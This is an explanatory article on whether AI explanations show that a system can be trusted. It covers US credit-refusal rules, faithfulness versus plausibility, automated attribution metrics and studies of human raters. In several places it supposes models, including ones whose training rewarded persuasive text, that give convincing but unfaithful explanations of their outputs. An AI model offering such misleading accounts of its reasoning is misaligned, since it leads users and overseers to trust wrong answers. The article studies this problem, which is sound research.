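# Are AI explanations evidence of trustworthiness? What human judgements and automated scores can show

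## What would make an explanation evidence that an AI system can be trusted?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to account for why an AI system produced a given output. In this field, an explanation is any output offered as such an account, for example a heat map over an image, a list of important inputs, a sentence about what would have changed the result, or a paragraph of reasons. Explanations are needed because many modern systems are neural networks with millions or billions of internal values, which no person can simply read. Developers and regulators often treat the ability to explain as a mark of trustworthiness, and they call an explanation good when people rate it highly or a formula gives it a high score. Such a rating or score is evidence that a system can be trusted only if untrustworthy systems are less likely to receive it.

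Consumer lending offers a small and familiar case. When a US lender refuses an application for credit, federal rules entitle the applicant to reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the agency that publishes these rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones, and a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" will do. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even where the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a debt. (The agency also issued a circular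 in 2022 on these notices where lenders use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives May 12, 2025 as the date it withdrew the circular. The circular was guidance, and the rule itself still applies.)

The commentary also leaves the lender a choice of method. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Take an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 55 and an applicant who scored 35:

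| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 14 | 4 | 26 | 16 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 8 |

The main reason for refusal is income under the first comparison and length of residence under the second, and a notice giving either reason would be accurate. An applicant who receives one of these notices and finds it clear and reasonable has learned something about the factors the system scored. The applicant still doesn't know whether those factors are good grounds for refusing a loan, whether anyone at the lender would correct a mistake, or what the system does with other people's applications.

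### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Features can be items such as income in a loan application or pixels in an image, where researchers usually draw the numbers as a heat map. The shortfalls in the table are a crude attribution, and they depend on the averages chosen for comparison. Many attribution methods similarly depend on a reference input, the values that stand for an absent feature. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques.

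A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. All other variables stay constant, and ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues allow that being told about several different changes may help an applicant more than being told only the smallest. They intend these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before applying again. None of these purposes requires seeing the model's internal logic, because a counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on facts outside the model.

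Language models can also produce text about their own answers, and these texts differ in origin. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes reasoning traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The large American developers generally show users a summary of it instead. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and argues for it. It can come from a different model, as in the paper's experiment, where one model answered the questions and another wrote the justifications.

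Readings of internal states start from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between its input and its output. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break these activations into many features, few of them active at once, which researchers then try to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning an activation directly into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. Researchers also use the closeness of the match to measure a description's quality, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and its researchers found some that mentioned details that were not in the model's input.

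### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system merits that trust. Either can exist without the other. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) point out that a judge may put great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly person may distrust a very reliable navigation system. They also reviewed experiments on whether explanations increase trust. Trust rose in some studies, did not change in others and fell in a few. An explanation that lowers trust has not failed if it exposed a real fault in the system.

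*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, a stated behaviour that a person expects of the system, such as classifying correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model if they believe it has that capability and accept the risk of being wrong. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This is testable in principle, because it must be possible to change warranted trust by changing the model's real ability to keep the contract.

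Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces, so the two are correlated. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same, and a user who trusted the model because of its interface would go on trusting it. That trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent and never fails the user. To test for this, an experimenter can measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again.

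A written explanation can work like the polished screen. Suppose a lender replaces its scoring model with a random number generator but keeps the software that writes fluent reasons. If loan officers rely on the scores as much as before, the reasons weren't giving them warranted trust even before the replacement.

Jacovi and Miller describe two ways for a system to earn warranted trust. The first is a record of good behaviour under a suitable evaluation, like a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses, which requires no explanation. The second is insight into the model's reasoning. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process has to match what the user already regards as sound reasoning. A lay user who doesn't know how an expert task should be done can't gain warranted trust this way, however simple the model is. Kästner and colleagues include a similar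 condition in their definition of trustworthiness. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to someone only if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. A cancer detector may therefore be trustworthy to its engineer but not to an oncologist. They argue that accurate explanations can supply the missing justification.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that actually led to the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is independent of both whether the explanation is faithful and whether the model was correct.

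A developer can easily make a system's explanations plausible without making them faithful, by attaching a text generator to a finished model and training the generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator will learn to write like people, but nothing in the training ties its text to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this sort, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The credit rules guard against the same danger by putting faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender who discloses the age of a car has given a faithful reason, even if the applicant finds it absurd.

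Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People can't check an explanation against the model's reasoning unless they already understand the model, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users will soon learn to accept answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation, so they will make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

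Perfect faithfulness is probably also impossible, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of input, instead of looking for one counterexample to declare a whole method unfaithful.

### Who or what does the judging

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three types that the field still uses. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task with the explanations. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the researcher counts whether they catch more errors. A demanding comparison is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This type of evaluation is slow and expensive, but it directly tests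 the system on what it was built to do.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, which tests how good the explanations look. Or they may receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. It measures simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict what the model will do. In a counterfactual version, participants work out what change to the input would change the output. Prediction has an advantage over rating because researchers can check the answers against what the model does. But a person can predict an output correctly for reasons other than what led the model to produce it.

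Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula stands in for quality, for example by counting how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it chiefly where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or formula in question, and they leave open which formulas are suitable for which real tasks. (Language models as judges came later and do not fit neatly into any of the three types.)

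Researchers have mostly tested explanations without human participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classifications, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The classifications matched the researchers' own reading in 88% of a small sample of 25, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between them is wide. The researchers also surveyed practitioners, of whom 58.8% wanted explanations to enhance trust and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty.

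### Three claims inside one word

Jacovi and Miller say that anyone who talks about trust should state the contract. As a source of contracts, they use the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which treat transparency, accountability, and robustness and safety as separate requirements. Calling a system trustworthy because it explains itself assumes, without argument, that a transparent system also meets the other requirements. The word "trustworthy" can be divided into three claims.

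The decision is justified if it rests on good grounds. For the loan, this means the facts about the applicant were correct and are a proper basis for refusing credit.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for a decision and can be made to put it right. This is separate from whether the decision was sound. A lender may refuse a loan for excellent reasons and ignore every complaint, or may refuse one by mistake and then answer for it promptly and fully.

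A system is safe if it will not cause serious harm in the conditions where people use it. Calling a system safe is therefore a claim about cases that no one has seen yet, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that for complex tasks nobody can list all the situations in which a system might fail. An explanation of why the system refused one request is about only that case, even if the explanation is faithful.

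Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) state in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that even in the best case, explainability does not imply that an AI system is trustworthy or that using it is justifiable. They add that explanations are almost never unique, as the two loan notices illustrate, so a developer can choose the one that makes the system look fair. But an explanation could still be some evidence of trustworthiness without implying it, just as a barometer reading can be evidence of rain without implying that it will rain.

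### When a good score counts as evidence

A good score is evidence for a claim only if the score would be less likely were the claim false. This applies what philosophers call the law of likelihood. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival exactly when it is more probable under the first hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities, not their absolute size, measures how strong the support is.

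An invented example shows how much depends on the ratio. Let half of all models be sound and half unsound, so that before seeing any explanation an observer should give a model a 0.5 chance of being sound. Suppose 90% of sound models yield a convincing explanation, and so do 80% of unsound ones. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the model is sound is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

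If 90% of sound models and 80% of unsound ones give a convincing explanation, seeing one raises the chance that a model is sound only from 0.5 to 0.53. If only 10% of unsound models give one, the chance rises to 0.90. The whole difference comes from the unsound models, because the rate for sound models is the same in both cases. A bad explanation can also be more informative than a good one. In the 80% case, an unconvincing explanation lowers the chance of soundness from 0.5 to 0.33, a much larger change than the rise to 0.53.

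The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes close to a real instance, though it tested whether people could judge single answers as correct, not whether they could judge models as sound. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them correct by design, and asked which answers were correct. Of the answers that participants accepted, 53% were correct when they saw the answer alone, 56% when they also saw an argument for it, 58% when they saw the reasoning trace, and 59% when they saw arguments for and against. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, but the accuracy figures imply that participants who saw it also accepted about 58% of the wrong ones. They were therefore roughly 1.3 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). Each condition had only 25 participants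 with eight problems each, so the order of the four conditions could easily be chance, but in all four, acceptance was only a weak sign that an answer was correct.

The classical school of statistics that goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law of likelihood, and some of the law's defenders apply it only where each hypothesis fixes a precise probability for the evidence. "The model is unsound" doesn't fix one, because it covers models with a coding error, models that learned a spurious pattern, and models whose training rewarded persuasive text. Models in the last group may produce convincing explanations more often than sound models do. Any figure such as 80% or 10% therefore depends on an assumed mix of faults. This seriously limits the use of numbers in the test, but researchers still have to try the explanation method on systems that they know to be faulty in ways that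 matter for the claim. If raters see explanations only from working systems, their ratings can supply the 90% but not the figure for unsound models.

The ratio also has to be worked out separately for each claim. The highlighting system that marks content words when its answer is right and punctuation when its answer is wrong gives excellent evidence about whether an answer is correct, but none about which words produced it. Similarly, a lender that obeys the disclosure rule may be much more likely to give an accurate list of scored factors than one that breaks it, but such a list may be about equally likely whether or not those factors are a fair reason to refuse the loan.

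## What do automated explanation metrics measure?

Functionally-grounded evaluation, which involves no people, relies on formulas known as automated metrics. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that had proposed such a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. More of these groups aim at faithfulness than at any other property, and most of the work concerns feature attributions. (Only two of the 41 groups had a published use on explanations in ordinary language.)

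Faithfulness metrics test an attribution indirectly. Researchers change the input, the training data or the model, and record what happens to the output or the explanation. They can't compare the attribution with the right answer because anyone who had that answer would not need the attribution, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

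### Deletion and insertion

If an attribution has found the features that a model relies on, removing them should change the output a lot. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores for image classifiers. For the deletion score, a program replaces the pixels with a constant colour, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and after each step records the probability that the model gives to its original class. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels replaced. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better.

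For example, suppose a lender's model computes f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where a is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, b is 1 for a long residence, c is 1 for a new car, and each is otherwise 0. An applicant with all three has the input (1,1,1) and an output of 1. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0, so the reference input is (0,0,0). Deleting a, then b, then c takes the output from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.33. The reverse order gives 0.67, so the ranking a, b, c scores better.

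Suppose the reference input is instead (1,0,0), an applicant with a steady income but a short residence and an old car. Deleting *a* then replaces a 1 with a 1, which changes nothing.

| Reference input | Order of deletion | Output before and after each deletion | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | a, b, c | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 |
| (0,0,0) | c, b, a | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.67 |
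| (1,0,0) | a, b, c | 1, 1, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.83 |
| (1,0,0) | c, b, a | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.77 |

With the new reference input, the reverse order gets the better deletion score, although the model, the applicant and the two rankings are the same. Both results are valid. Income is the main reason this applicant scored 1 and not 0, but it can't explain why the applicant did better than someone who also has a steady income. A deletion score therefore measures how well a ranking fits one particular comparison, and the choice of replacement values determines that comparison.

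For images the choice is harder, because no colour means "nothing here". Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence, for example when a classifier mistakes an oval patch for a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what was in a small blurred patch. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) started insertion from a black image, and found that heat maps that spread importance widely did better on insertion while sharper maps did better on deletion. It favours deletion because that test begins from the real image and so uses inputs closer to it.

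Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attribution methods, deletes the most relevant features first and reports the average drop in the output, so a higher score is better. In the lender's model with reference input (0,0,0), the ranking a, b, c scores 0.33 as an area under the curve and (0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.63 as an average drop. Each is the better of the two possible results on its measure, but a reader who confused the two measures would draw the wrong conclusion.

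### Shapley values

Deletion removes features in a single order, and where features interact, the order affects how much each one seems to matter. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every order. For feature i in a set N of n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and all the others take their reference values. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds once the features in S are present, and the first bracket gives the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the reference input.

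In the lender's model the features don't interact, so each one adds the same amount in any order. The Shapley values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with reference input (0,0,0), but 0, 0.3 and 0.1 with (1,0,0). Order does matter for a lender that approves only applicants with both a steady income and a long residence. If the reference applicant has neither, whichever feature is added second changes the decision from rejection to approval, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. If the reference applicant has only a steady income, income gets 0 and residence gets 1. Shapley values therefore still depend on the reference input, which supplies the values for absent features, even though averaging removes the dependence on order.

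(Other popular methods depend on it too. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference input to the real one. Hooker and colleagues used a black image as the reference.)

The choice of reference input matters when a deletion score is used to compare attribution methods. With reference input (1,0,0), the Shapley values rank the features b, c, a. If the test also uses (1,0,0), this order has a deletion score of 0.70, which is the best (lowest) possible. If the test uses (0,0,0), the same order scores 0.60, while the best possible is 0.33. A method can therefore rank first on a benchmark because its designers and the benchmark's designers happened to choose the same reference input.

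### Removing features and retraining

Deleting pixels also produces images unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held enough information to identify most of the images. Most of the original drop therefore came from the damaged images being unfamiliar to the classifier. A deletion curve can fall steeply for the same reason, even if the explanation ranks the pixels badly.

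Their alternative is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in both the training set and the test set. The researchers replace the top 10% with the average colour, train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five models at each level to average out random variation. A larger fall in accuracy means a better score for the attribution method. For comparison, they also score two rankings that don't depend on the model, a random one and one from a simple edge detector. In their experiments, plain gradients (how sensitive the output is to each pixel), integrated gradients and a method called guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared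 and VarGrad, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues also tested the metric on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy began to fall quite early, as if the ranking had some merit. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone, correctly showing that the ranking was worthless.

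Retraining introduces other problems. The new model isn't the one that produced the explanation, and it may learn to rely on different features. If two features carry the same information, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged even though the original model used it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is. Dembinsky and colleagues note that ROAR scores a method by its average over a whole dataset. That average is little help in judging the explanation of a single decision.

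### Stability, sparsity and overlap

Stability metrics start from the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. A program makes small changes to an input x, discards any changed version that alters the prediction, and computes a new explanation for each of the rest. One common score is the largest value of

distance between the explanations of x and x′ / distance between x and x′

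over the nearby inputs x′, and lower is better. A method that returned the same heat map for every image would have a perfect score of zero. And if a model really does switch from one reason to another between two similar applicants, a faithful explanation has to switch as well, and will look unstable.

Sparsity metrics measure how few features an explanation uses. The simplest counts the features whose attribution exceeds some threshold. Another divides each attribution by the total to get shares p and computes their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one feature has all the importance and highest when all features have equal shares. For the lender's model, the Shapley values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.30 bits. Changing only the reference input gives the values 0, 0.3 and 0.1, a sparser explanation with an entropy of 0.81 bits.

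In images, sparsity scores can also conflict with what people would call simple. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that three standard sparsity metrics rated heat maps with one compact region as more complex than maps of scattered dots. The formulas treat each pixel separately, so a few isolated pixels score as simpler than a solid patch.

Overlap metrics compare an explanation with a region that someone has marked as relevant. In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside the marked region, and the result is the share of explanations that score a hit. Intersection over union uses all the pixels an explanation highlights. It divides the area shared by the explanation and the marked region by the total area they cover together. If an explanation highlights 40 pixels, the region has 50 and they share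 30, the score is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

An overlap score measures different things depending on where the reference region came from. Of the 119 publications that Dembinsky and colleagues list under this heading, 69 use regions or reasons supplied by people. These scores measure plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what people would point to, because the model may have used something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that correctly highlights the road scores lower because the road is outside the box that a person drew around the car.

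### What synthetic data can supply

The other 50 publications use synthetic data, where the researchers control which features determine the right label. Li and colleagues painted patches onto some images and reversed those images' labels, so a model could predict the labels correctly only by using the patch. A faithful explanation should highlight the patch. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, three attribution methods scored between 0.998 and 1.000 out of 1, while random maps scored about 0.08. The test clearly distinguished the three methods from random maps, but barely from one another.

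A perfect score also applies only to a model that has learned to detect painted patches. The same method may do worse on a model that combines hundreds of weak signals, as a credit model might. Dembinsky and colleagues add that synthetic datasets sometimes have more than one valid reason for a label, and that scoring against the intended reason assumes that a model with accurate predictions must have used it.

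Some researchers use models simple enough to read, such as linear formulas and small decision trees. They then know how the model works, but can still be unsure whether an explanation of it is right. For example, the best ranking of features in the lender's formula changed with the reference input, even though the formula is transparent.

Agreement between different attribution methods is another possible substitute for a known answer. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend this criterion on the grounds that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same error. They accept that all the methods may still agree on a wrong explanation, so they require each method to give consistent results across related cases before its agreement with others counts. The argument is weaker when methods share an assumption. For example, several methods that use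 a black image to represent absence may agree for that reason alone.

### Randomising the model

Researchers often can't tell whether an explanation is right, but they can check whether it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed heat maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The randomised network has learned nothing, so its heat maps should look very different from the originals.

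Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer. The maps from guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients fell in between. The pattern of positive and negative values in its maps stopped resembling the original almost at once, but a person could easily have missed the difference because the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

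In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without any model. An object's outlines look like a sensible explanation because people expect a classifier to respond to the object.

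These experiments supply the known faulty case that a likelihood ratio requires. If a trained network and a randomised one yield nearly the same heat map, the map is no evidence of which network produced it. The experiments were designed to test attribution methods, but they also give reason to doubt the usual metrics. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed the randomisation tests had performed well on those metrics.

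Passing these tests isn't enough either, since plain gradients passed them and still did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. The result for guided backpropagation is also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the weight test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. In a picture with a single object, a method that traces outlines and one that finds the relevant object may produce much the same map.

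### Do the metrics agree?

Metrics that all measure faithfulness should favour the same explanations. Li and colleagues computed five scores for many pairs of models and attribution methods. Two use deletion: the average drop described above, and a gap score, which is the average difference between deleting the least important features first and deleting the most important first. A consensus score measures how closely the explanation for one model resembles the average explanation over several models. Infidelity is the error when the attributions are used to predict how random changes to the input affect the output. The fifth is the patch test. The table gives the correlations between the scores. Because lower infidelity is better, its sign is reversed so that a positive correlation always means agreement.

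| | Average drop | Gap | Consensus | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.29 | | | |
| Consensus | −0.01 | 0.58 | | |
| Infidelity | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.59 | |
| Patch test | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

The gap, consensus and infidelity scores agree moderately with one another, but several other pairs of metrics hardly agree at all. On ResNet-50, the average drop barely separates GradCAM (0.628) from random maps (0.599), because removing almost any pixels soon disrupts the network's predictions. The gap score largely cancels this effect by subtracting the result for one deletion order from the result for the other, and on it GradCAM scored 0.424 and random maps 0.008. The top-ranked method also depended on the metric. Integrated gradients came first on the average drop, GradCAM on the gap and SmoothGrad on infidelity.

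In a larger study, Klein and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods under 20 metrics and tested whether the metrics ranked each method more consistently than expected by chance. For three methods on image data, including Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, the rankings were more consistent than chance in a large majority of cases. For four others, including one that covers parts of the image in turn, this was true in only about 27% of cases. The type of network and the dataset had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed. A researcher who reports only one or two metrics can therefore get a favourable result by chance or by choosing metrics that favour the method.

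Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods under each, and reporting both the average and the spread of each method's ranks. This guards against selective reporting, but not against an error the metrics share. In the same study, the three sparsity metrics agreed almost perfectly, and they were the ones that scored scattered dots above compact regions.

### What defenders use the scores for

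Petsiuk and colleagues consider it an advantage that automated metrics don't involve people. A model may identify cows by the grass around them, and a metric that doesn't depend on human expectations can give a high score to an explanation that reveals this. Automated scores are also inexpensive and repeatable. A developer who changes an attribution method can rerun the same tests in an afternoon to check whether its explanations have become unstable or stopped depending on the model's weights.

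Adebayo and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for their tests. A method whose output doesn't depend on the model can't help anyone debug the model, so a failure is a reason to reject the method for that purpose before anyone relies on it. ROAR's comparison with random rankings likewise gives a reason to reject methods that do no better than random. Failing these tests is stronger evidence than passing them, because a method can beat a random ranking and still be badly wrong about a particular decision.

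Developers can also use the scores to choose a method for a given purpose. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for this and tests it on a classifier of film reviews. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, came closest to the phrases that people had marked. A developer looking for a fault in the classifier would give most weight to the faithfulness scores, though the correlations in M4 suggest that another set of faithfulness metrics could have ranked a different method first.

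Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners to combine several metrics and to compare each score with that of a random or naive explanation, since few metrics have a threshold for a good score. Actual practice is less careful. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 35.3% of respondents had used quantitative metrics and 38.2% had relied on sanity checks, while 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn about explanation methods that optimise a metric while generating the explanation, as many counterfactual methods do. For these methods, a high score on that metric mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

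## What are people judging when they rate an explanation?

No formula can show whether an explanation is useful to its reader, so researchers also run studies with people. These studies measure four different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

| Measure | What participants do | What researchers can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or clarity | Rate the explanation | Nothing |
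| Reported trust | Say how far they trust the system | The system's real reliability, if the study varies it |
| Prediction | Predict the model's output | The model's actual output |
| Decision quality | Do a task with the system's help | The right answer to the task |

The first two measures record attitudes, and the last two record performance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people classified beer reviews with an AI's help. When an expert had written the explanations, 53% of participants called them useful, compared with 38% when the AI had generated them, but the two groups made about equally accurate decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by another team in which participants performed best in the conditions they liked and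 trusted least.

Someone who can predict a model's outputs may still make poor decisions. For example, a loan officer might be able to predict every refusal by a model that penalises old cars without knowing which applicants would repay.

### What a rater can see

As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people can't check an explanation against a model's reasoning unless they already understand the model. Without that understanding, they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. If one lender's model refuses an applicant because of income and another's because of postcode, but both lenders send the same notice about low income, raters will give the two notices the same score.

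Asking raters to score "faithfulness" instead doesn't give them any more information. Unfaithful explanations may sometimes differ in style from faithful ones, but raters could use that difference only if someone who had studied the model told them what to look for.

A small master's thesis shows how easily faithfulness and plausibility get confused. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people rated explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications under four conditions. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. But that measure was based on words that human annotators had marked as important, so it also reflects plausibility, and the model may have used other words. The trust ratings are easier to interpret. When the classification was wrong, average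 trust was still 96–98% of its level when the classification was right.

### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

Plausibility is still a popular target. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020. Among the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68. Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop selecting or training explanation methods for plausibility, even when the explanations are reasonably faithful.

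Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there. People judge a colleague's explanation by whether it fits common knowledge, but a model may have learned something quite different from what people know. If developers keep the model fixed and adjust only the explanation method to produce more plausible explanations, the explanations of wrong answers become more plausible too. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer misleading.

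Their main argument concerns decisions that a person and an AI make together. In a simplified version, the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the person alone is right in a share *h*, and their errors are independent. The person either accepts the AI's answer or uses their own. If the person accepts a share *t* of the AI's right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, the pair's accuracy is

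a·t + h·[a(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − f)].

The first term covers right answers that the person accepts. The second covers cases where the person rejects the AI's answer and is right alone. If plausibility decides what the person accepts, and is unrelated to whether the AI is right, then *t* and *f* are the same number *p*. The formula becomes p·a + (1 − p)·h, a weighted average of the two accuracies, so the pair can't do better than its better member. Jin and colleagues prove this as a theorem. They also prove that beating both members requires *t* to exceed *f* by enough. The following invented figures assume that the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time:

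| Explanations | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly convincing, whether the AI is right or wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Very convincing, whether the AI is right or wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Convincing mainly when the AI is right | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Very convincing when the AI is right, nearly as convincing when it is wrong | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

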